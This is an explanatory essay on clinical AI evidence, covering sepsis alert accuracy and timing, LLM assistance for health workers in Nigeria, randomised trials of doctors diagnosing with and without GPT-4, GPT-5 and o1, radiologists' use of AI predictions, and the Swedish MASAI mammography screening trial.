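People who learn that an alarm is usually wrong tend to respond more slowly, check less carefully or stop responding, which hospital staff call alert fatigue. False alarms therefore reduce the number of real cases caught. If software flags 60% of sepsis cases and staff act on only half of those alerts, at most 30% of patients with sepsis can benefit from the alerts.

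Correct alerts can also add to alert fatigue if they tell staff something they already know. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable balance between fatigue and better decisions. The Epic model has fallen far below that. Tuttle and colleagues think hospitals probably could not sustain 24 false alerts for every true one.

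One common remedy is to mute further alerts for a patient for several hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same remedy, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who later developed sepsis had often set off a false alert earlier, and the mute that followed also silenced the correct alert.

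Staff may tolerate more alerts if they can see the reasons for them. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis alert, showed clinicians which factors had triggered it. According to an AMA article, clinicians were much more likely to respond than in previous studies, and the researchers suspected that showing these factors was the reason.

### The seconds a driver needs

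A correct warning is useless if it leaves no time to act. The time a driver needs depends on the car's stopping distance.

Suppose a car is travelling at speed *v* towards a stationary lorry. The driver takes a reaction time *t* to respond to a warning, during which the car covers a distance *vt*. The driver then brakes at a constant rate *a*, and the car covers a further *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. The warning must therefore come at least *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) from the lorry. Dividing this distance by *v* gives the time to collision, the seconds left before impact at the current speed, at which the driver needs the warning:

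warning time = *t* + *v*/(2*a*)

At 70 mph (31.3 metres per second), a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 1.5 + 2.2, or about 3.7 seconds. The car is then 117 metres from the lorry. A distracted driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs 4.7 seconds. If a wet road halves the braking rate, even the quicker driver needs about 6 seconds. When the vehicle ahead is moving at a steady speed, *v* is the difference between the two speeds, so the driver needs less time.

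A late warning can still reduce the harm. If it comes 2.5 seconds before impact, the driver in the first example brakes for the last 31 metres and hits the lorry at about 52 mph instead of 70, with 45% less energy. If it comes 1.5 seconds or less before impact, the driver has no time to brake. The warning in the Philadelphia crash came well under 1.5 seconds before impact. Automatic braking doesn't have to wait for the driver to react, so at 70 mph it can avoid the collision by starting only about 2.2 seconds before impact.

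Earlier warnings are more likely to be false alarms. Nearly four seconds before a possible collision, an attentive driver may be about to brake or change lanes, and the vehicle ahead may be about to move off. A system that waits two more seconds can judge the danger more reliably, but by then the driver can no longer stop in time. The share of a car's warnings that are correct is therefore a poor measure of their value unless we also know how early they came.

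### Warning staff before they suspect sepsis

Sepsis develops over hours, so doctors have more time than drivers. But an alert can help only if it comes before staff suspect sepsis, and it is hard to know exactly when they first suspect it.

The first Epic model did badly in outside tests. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while alerting on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Of the patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 (7%) whom staff had not treated with antibiotics in time. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the figure Epic had reported. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had defined sepsis by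 billing codes, which the researcher considered imprecise, but that its analysis was not wrong.

Kamran and colleagues then showed that the model's measured accuracy depended heavily on which predictions were counted. Across 77,582 hospitalisations at the same university, the AUC was 0.87 when they included every prediction up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only predictions made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. An order for antibiotics, for example, is a good sign that a doctor is worried. Epic replied that other organisations, using different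 workflows, had found that the model improved patients' outcomes.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's alerts in two county emergency departments. Only 7.6% of alerts came within six hours of actual sepsis, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

Even a long lead time can be misleading. Many studies measure it up to when a patient meets the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of both infection and failing organs. Researchers commonly take orders for cultures and antibiotics as the sign of infection, so a patient may not count as septic until a doctor has begun treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics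 seven hours before the patient met the definition, so an alert with a six-hour lead time would come an hour after they would have begun treatment.

Epic released its second model in 2022, and the newer evidence is better. Wong and colleagues compared the timing of its alerts with that of the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test, which can reveal poor circulation. The model missed 40% of cases at the chosen threshold. Among the patients it caught, the median alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the health system. The AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they measured it against this earlier point. The researchers excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site because the patient became septic within the first hour, before a blood count was available. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using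 the new model, but more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

A few hours' warning might still not help patients if staff ignore it or would have acted soon anyway. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found that only three of 11 studies of sepsis alerts had looked beyond accuracy at what happened in the clinic. One of the three studied TREWS. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they had received antibiotics, those whose clinicians promptly confirmed the alert were less likely to die. This was encouraging, but the study did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly, so a prompt response might also reflect a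 quieter ward or a more obvious case.

Randomised trials give stronger evidence, but their results are mixed. The same review covers a trial with 598 emergency patients in which an alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai trial, 68.4% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% in the other group, although the median time fell by only four minutes.

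The SCREEN trial, summarised by Critical Care Reviews, measured deaths. Hospital wards switched on electronic sepsis screening at different times in a random order, so researchers could compare wards with and without it. Screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days, and patients with an alert were more likely to have a lactate test and receive fluids, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). The screening used a simple bedside score, so the result supports early warning more than it supports machine learning. A similarly designed trial tested machine-learning alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, and found no benefit. Its main measure of early treatment was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other, as *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026)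 reports.

The response to an alert may matter as much as the prediction. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called the hospital's emergency team when a patient's risk score rose. Mortality was lower with the system, but this was an association, and other changes may have contributed. Automatic calls prevent a tired nurse from dismissing an alert, but they also send the whole team to every false alarm.

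### Judging safety from records, tests and outcomes

Deaths and injuries are the most direct measures of safety, but they are often too rare to show quickly whether a system makes people safer. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, one of the health systems in the Epic study, 168 patients with sepsis died in hospital during about a year. If an alert prevented one in ten of those deaths, it would save about 17 people. But the annual total could easily vary by about 13 by chance, so the hospital would struggle to detect the benefit. Crash researchers have the same problem, so they compare large fleets of cars with and without a feature.

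Quicker methods do not measure harm directly. The federal braking standard relies on track tests, and medical researchers often ask experts to read patients' records. Experts can review hundreds of records in a few weeks, but they depend on what somebody wrote down. If a health worker never asks a feverish patient about a stiff neck, the notes may look consistent with flu even if the patient has meningitis.

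Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested how much this matters. Earlier studies of LLMs in working clinics, including one in Kenya, relied on reviews of records. Abaluck and colleagues also ran laboratory tests and asked doctors who had examined the same patients.

The study took place between January and May 2025 at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first and wrote a plan covering diagnosis, tests and treatment. An LLM then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. In *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) identify the LLM as GPT-4. Each patient therefore had two plans, one written without the LLM and one with it. Neither affected the patient's care, because a doctor at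 the clinic examined the patient independently and provided the treatment.

Research staff also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the results came back, the doctor rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one was assisted. Because of a software error, doctors in the first weeks always saw the unassisted plan first. The researchers therefore used doctors' ratings only from the 491 later, properly blinded visits, about 450 of which had complete ratings. They used all 660 visits to compare the plans with each other and with the test results.

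The health workers often took the LLM's advice, changing their prescriptions in 54% of visits, their diagnoses in 41% and their tests in 33%. In 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care.

The doctors who had examined the patients saw little improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the unassisted plans, and the LLM reduced this by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The share of plans missing a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The doctors judged the assisted and unassisted plans equally harmful in 51% of cases. Weak evidence suggested that the LLM prevented a few of the very worst plans.

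The laboratory results were also mixed. The LLM's advice led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money and trouble. They also dropped one that would have been positive. In that case, the LLM had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan. The advice added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, with one positive result in each group. It did not significantly improve the match between treatment and disease for any of the three conditions.

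Academic doctors who read the notes judged the LLM's effect much more favourably than the clinic doctors did. Two of them reviewed each of 59 cases, which the researchers had chosen because the clinic doctor had rated the unassisted plan as very harmful or had rated the assisted and unassisted plans very differently. The academics found errors in 63% of the unassisted plans. The LLM reduced this by 16 percentage points and reduced the share of plans with a risk of long-term harm from 20% to about 12%. The clinic doctors' ratings of the same cases showed no significant improvement.

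The academics had the clinic doctor's notes and the test results as well as the health worker's record. Most of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The LLM prompted health workers to do more about it, and the academics valued this more than the clinic doctors did. The academics had more training and may have had a better sense of the long-term danger. But the clinic doctors had met the patients, and may have thought that treating blood pressure would not solve the problem the patients came in with, or that the patients would not keep up the treatment.

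The study also shows why so many changes did little good. The LLM made 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the helpful ones. Poor notes were part of the problem, since the LLM's advice on tests improved when the researchers gave it the clinic doctor's observations instead. Even then, it made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

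Abaluck and colleagues concluded that this kind of support for health workers was "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. That may be fair for GPT-4, which was an old model when they published, but a newer one might give better advice. Their comparison also treats the clinic doctor's judgement as the standard, and the academics may have been right about blood pressure. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients treated under each plan for years, and no patient in this study received a plan that the LLM had helped to write.

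## Whether a doctor with AI diagnoses better than either alone

The health workers in Nigeria could barely tell the LLM's helpful recommendations from the rest, and any doctor who works with an AI has to make the same distinction. If the AI diagnoses better than the doctor, the two together can beat it only if the doctor is more likely to accept right advice than wrong advice. A short calculation gives the difference required.

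### How well the doctor has to choose

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, an AI diagnoses 90% correctly, and their errors are independent, so the cases the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for the doctor. Then both are right in 72% of cases (0.8 × 0.9), only the AI is right in 18%, only the doctor in 8%, and neither in 2%.

Now the doctor sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. Let *a* be the share of right advice that the doctor accepts in the cases where only the AI is right. Let *b* be the share of wrong advice that the doctor rejects in the cases where only the doctor is right. The percentage of cases that the pair gets right is

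72 + 18*a* + 8*b*

A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad accepts both at the same rate, so *b* equals 1 − *a* and the score is 80 + 10*a*. This ranges from 80% for a doctor who ignores the AI to 90% for one who always defers to it. A doctor who accepts 90% of the right advice and rejects half of the wrong advice scores 72 + 16.2 + 4, or 92.2%.

To beat the AI, the doctor has to correct more cases than they get wrong by rejecting right advice, so 8*b* must be greater than 18(1 − *a*). A doctor who rejects half of the right advice loses nine points and can regain at most eight, even by catching every error the AI makes.

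Assuming that the doctor and the AI make errors independently is optimistic, since an unusual disease is likely to mislead both. If the doctor is right in only 40% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, the share where only the doctor is right falls from 8% to 4%. The same *a* and *b* then produce a score of 90.6%, only 0.6 points above the AI alone, which barely justifies the doctor's time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory of when assistance helps and when it harms on this overlap between what the person and the AI know.

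### The average over 106 experiments

Emanuel and his co-authors rely on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Some tested doctors, and others tested students or people recruited online.

The researchers expressed the results as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI did better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

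The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination performed worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. People identified 81% of bird photographs correctly alone and 90% with the AI. In detecting fake hotel reviews, their accuracy rose from 55% alone to 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%.

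Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, doctors will get worse at supervising AI on any task where it comes to outperform them, which is when the first camp most needs them to supervise it well. This is a hypothesis, and most of the experiments did not involve professionals who train for a decade, as doctors do.

The experiments may also have given people little chance to learn how far to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. A typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice. When the AI explained its answers and people also received this feedback,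 the combination tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30, a difference that could be due to chance). When the AI gave explanations without feedback, the combination did clearly worse (*g* = −0.31). None of the studies deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between them could explain these results. Doctors may not learn much from ordinary practice either, since a radiologist can wait months to hear whether a faint shadow was cancer, or never hear at all.

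### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were drawn from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

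Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% when the researchers wrote the prompt. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review from 2026, points out that the trial rules out a large benefit from assistance but not a modest one. The review also notes that nobody tested the proposed reasons why physicians using GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone, which include poor prompts and doctors who stuck to their first impression. The 92% is a share of the available points, not of patients correctly diagnosed. A marking scheme that rewards thorough written reasoning probably suits an LLM better than a physician with nine minutes for each case.

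Several of the same researchers then tried to close the gap by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians the same six cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The doctor and the AI each analysed the case, then the AI listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% and those who wrote their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% unaided. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the assisted doctors' scores.

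This is the best evidence that how doctors use an LLM matters, because the model was much the same as in the earlier trial. But the unaided score came from the doctor-first group's own answers before they saw the AI's, so some of their improvement may have come from looking at the case twice. In that group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83.

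Letting the doctor go first also changed the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, despite instructions to ignore the doctor's view, and 3% of the time when it had not. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to catch its errors. Having the doctor go first protects radiologists from the AI's influence, but the software may also need to withhold the doctor's answer from the AI.

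Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases. Most of the 97 participants were kidney specialists. Participants without AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, compared with 57.5% for those who saw GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

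| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ordinary chat (rubric points) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-4, structured comparison (rubric points) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| GPT-5, kidney cases (right diagnosis in top three) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The kidney trial also recorded how doctors responded to each suggestion, so *a* can be estimated. Doctors began with a wrong answer in 178 cases where GPT-5 was right, and they corrected 85 of them, so *a* was about 0.48. They gave up only one of their 69 initially right answers after seeing a wrong suggestion. The 93 corrections they failed to make outnumber all the answers they had right at the start, so under-reliance would have kept them below GPT-5 even if they had rejected every wrong suggestion. Trials that plant errors in the AI's advice measure *b* better, because a strong model makes too few mistakes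 of its own.

Other studies with recent models also find large gains over unaided doctors. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors in China diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Average accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. These doctors also saw each case twice, but a second look is unlikely to explain a gain of about 25 points on diseases that many of them had probably never seen.

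The form of the advice can affect how much it helps. In a 2026 radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors' accuracy rose by 5 percentage points with a plain answer from an LLM and by 2.5 with a list of possible diagnoses. Neither gain was statistically significant, although doctors who received LLM advice in any format did better overall than those who received none.

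### Why radiologists misuse good predictions

Researchers can study what goes wrong more closely with chest X-rays, because the AI's advice is a number and they can calculate how much weight a reader should give it. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read old cases. Its co-authors include Rajpurkar, who proposed separate roles for radiologists and AI. The radiologists saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease for some X-rays but not others, and had the patient's clinical history for only some cases. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

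The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating doctors, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The doctors did move their estimates towards the AI's, but the predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve accuracy, so the doctors had useful information that the AI lacked.

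Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own opinion, which on its own would have made the AI less useful but never harmful. They also treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, though it came from the image they had just read. Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and thinks pneumonia is 60% likely, and the AI also estimates 60%. If the chance of pneumonia was 50% before either reading, two independent readings would justify an estimate of about 69%. But if the AI is responding to the same patch, the estimate should stay near 60%, because raising it would count the patch twice.

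The researchers then worked out who should read each case, given how these radiologists behaved. Most cases were best left to the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. This directly supports role separation, but better training could weaken the argument, because many more cases would go to the assisted radiologist if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They found it best to automate cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing people the AI's prediction on those cases added almost nothing.

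In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays for 15 findings. AI made some of them more accurate and others less. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest radiology, nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would gain, which makes it harder for a hospital to offer AI only to the radiologists who benefit.

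Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI than stronger ones. A careless analysis would have shown that they did, because a radiologist who does badly on a set of cases partly through bad luck will tend to do better on the next attempt, with or without help. Yu and colleagues removed this effect by measuring each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the benefit from AI on another, and the apparent advantage for weaker radiologists mostly disappeared. The AI's accuracy mattered more, since its larger errors made radiologists' readings worse.

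### Letting software combine the answers

If people are bad at combining their judgement with an AI's, software could do it for them. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, a website where doctors practise diagnosis. The researchers had 40,762 lists of diagnoses from physicians, and asked five LLMs, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for their five most likely diagnoses in each case.

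Nobody saw anyone else's answer. The software first matched different names for the same disease. It then gave each diagnosis a full point for ranking first on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. It multiplied these points by a weight that depended on how accurate the source had been on other cases. The diagnosis with the most points went first on the joint list.

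One doctor plus one LLM did better than either alone, and groups of several doctors and LLMs did best. This held even though four of the five models beat the average physician, and all five together beat 85% of physicians. Combining them helps because people and LLMs tend to make different mistakes. Two LLMs are more likely to choose the same wrong diagnosis than an LLM and a doctor are. Correct answers all name the same disease, while wrong answers are spread across thousands of possible diseases.

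The doctors' and LLMs' errors were also far from independent. Individual physicians listed the right diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30% to 38% of the cases that a given LLM had missed. The doctors still had plenty to contribute, but they added least to the best model, so their contribution may have shrunk since 2024. Zöller and colleagues also regard the gains they measured as an upper limit, because the website's editors choose cases for their teaching value and probably leave out many of the simple ones that doctors see every day.

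With this method, no doctor makes the final choice, so none has to decide whether to accept advice. A clinic that used it would still need someone to act on the joint list, and that person might overrule the list as readily as the kidney specialists overruled GPT-5. A doctor would also have to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which takes time.

### AI alone against doctors

The most prominent recent comparison is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026). It tested OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, on the cases of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. At three points in each patient's stay, o1 and two experienced physicians proposed diagnoses based on the text in the medical record so far. Two other physicians graded the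 answers and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The percentages are the share of cases with the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. o1 led the better physician by nine patients at triage and by two at admission. Rodman, a senior author of the study and a critic of handing decisions to AI, told Michigan Public that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026). The study used real, unedited records, unlike most of the others.

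This does not mean that o1 could run the emergency department. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected to a press release that described the AI as better at "emergency room decisions". The task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, but emergency doctors often have to make other decisions, such as who can't wait and who can safely go home. The physicians in the comparison also worked only from the record, without seeing the patient.

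Other comparisons on real cases had similar results. *Performance evaluation of large language models*, a 2026 study of 154 emergency patients in Zhejiang, found that DeepSeek-V3 made the right main diagnosis in 90.0% of cases, ChatGPT-4o in 86.0%, and junior emergency doctors in 77.5%. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, found that three LLMs did better overall than a practising specialist, who scored 80%, but worse than the chief physician on questions that required reasoning. The study tested only one doctor at each level, so it is weak evidence about senior doctors in general.

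The wider record is less favourable to AI. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies in which LLMs outperformed humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those comparisons involved older models, but one would expect a difference between realistic and artificial tasks given how researchers write test cases.

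### Why written cases favour the AI

Wachter's objection about curated facts applies to most of these trials. By the time a case is written up, someone has asked the right questions, examined the patient, ordered tests and left out most of what turned out not to matter. The case also usually has one right answer and enough information to reach it.

Written cases also remove some of a doctor's advantages. An experienced physician notices that a patient is grey, breathless or frightened, but a written case includes this only if somebody recorded it. Everett and colleagues add that LLMs learn from large amounts of text, including structured cases like these, so the format may suit them.

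Even within written cases, an AI's performance depends on the stage of diagnosis. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models were weakest at listing the possible diagnoses and stronger at choosing the final one. Doctors also find diagnosis difficult at triage, when little information is available, so o1 could be at its weakest there and still have a large lead over them.

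### Why older trials understate current models

The evidence also makes AI look worse than it now is, because the studies tested older models. Goh's trial took place in late 2023. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, some 16 months before the Science paper appeared, and developers have since replaced GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 with stronger models. Brodeur and colleagues show how much models can improve in one generation. On five cases about how to manage a patient, GPT-4 had a median score of 42% and a preview version of o1 scored 89%. On 70 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the share in which the AI named the exact diagnosis or a very close one rose from 73% to 89%. The six cases from Goh's trial left little room to improve, and the AI's result rose from 92% to 97%.

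Stronger models should also help the doctors who use them, because more of the advice will be right. But they raise the score that a doctor with AI has to beat, which is the AI's score alone. The kidney doctors who used GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than their unaided colleagues but 20 points lower than GPT-5 alone. Trials of GPT-4 therefore probably underestimate both what AI can do alone and what doctors can do with it, and they can't show whether the gap between the two is closing.

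### What this means for the three views

Doctors usually diagnose written cases better with AI than without it, which is encouraging for the AMA. That is a good reason to provide the software if the law or the patient requires a doctor to decide. The AMA's stronger claim, that a doctor should always have the last word because the two together are more accurate, is poorly supported. Doctors who consulted an LLM did not outscore the LLM alone in any of the three randomised trials above.

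Those trials support the argument made by Emanuel and his co-authors, at least for diagnosis from text, but the Max Planck results are harder to reconcile with it. The doctors' independent answers contained information that the models lacked, and the software could use it even though the average doctor was less accurate than most of the models. In the other studies, much of the loss in accuracy seems to occur when doctors decide whether to take advice. Removing the doctor avoids that loss but also discards the doctor's knowledge. It is unclear how much this still matters with current models, or whether any of these gains in accuracy make patients healthier.

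Role separation fits the radiology results best, though researchers have mostly calculated its benefits from data on other arrangements. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis divided the work between person and machine in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. Zöller and colleagues suggest a version that would be fairly easy to try: a doctor and an AI diagnose each case separately, and a second doctor looks at it only if they disagree. For the doctor and AI in the calculation above, this would send 26% to 28% of cases to the second doctor, including every case that only the first doctor or only the AI got right.

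## Whether patients fare better when doctors use AI

Trials with written cases cannot show whether AI improves anyone's health, because the answers don't affect any patient's treatment. Studies of real patients come closer. A Swedish trial screened more than 100,000 women for breast cancer, half of them with AI, and counted the cancers diagnosed over the following two years. In Nairobi, researchers gave an LLM to half the clinicians in a chain of clinics and phoned the patients two weeks later.

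### The first generation of mammography software

An earlier wave of breast screening software began in 1998, when the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection program for mammograms. It marked suspicious areas using visual features that engineers had specified by hand. According to *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*, fewer than about 5% of clinics used computer-aided detection until Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying extra for mammograms read with it. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, at a cost of more than $400 million a year.

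Early studies were promising. In a large British trial, one radiologist with the software did about as well as two without it. Results from everyday American practice were worse. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study by Fenton and colleagues, covering 1998 to 2002, in which radiologists were less accurate overall when they used the software. A later study, published in 2011, found that radiologists using the software called back more healthy women without catching more cancers.

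Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) published one of the largest comparisons, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. It covered 495,818 mammograms that radiologists read with detection software and 129,807 that they read without it. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* reports that sensitivity and specificity were no different. The software led to more diagnoses of cancer in situ, abnormal growth that has not spread beyond the duct where it began and may never do so.

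MDedge reported that radiologists who worked both at clinics with the software and at clinics without it had lower sensitivity where they had it. Comparing the same radiologists is less likely to mislead than comparing clinics, because clinics that bought the software may have differed from those that did not. The radiologists may have looked less carefully at areas the software had left unmarked. By then, American clinics had been using it for more than a decade.

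### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

Newer programs learn what cancer looks like from examples. Transpara, the one used in Sweden, was trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations, including old mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared screening with the AI system Transpara to ordinary Swedish practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and the second can see the first's opinion. A second reader finds roughly one extra cancer for every 2,300 women screened. That is a lot of reading for each extra cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

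Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned it to one of the two groups. In the AI group, Transpara gave it a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of mammograms received each score. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In earlier studies of old mammograms, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had scored 10.

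The radiologists knew the score before they read the images. They first read the images without marks, and if the score was 8 or above, they read them again with the software's marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to call back the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the other group, the software did not analyse the images.

Transpara therefore assisted the radiologists, as the old software had, and also took over the decision about which mammograms needed a second reader. This is a cautious form of role separation, since a radiologist still looked at every image.

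### What happened to the 105,915 women

The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main outcome, interval cancers. Screening does not find these cancers, and doctors diagnose them before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

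| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
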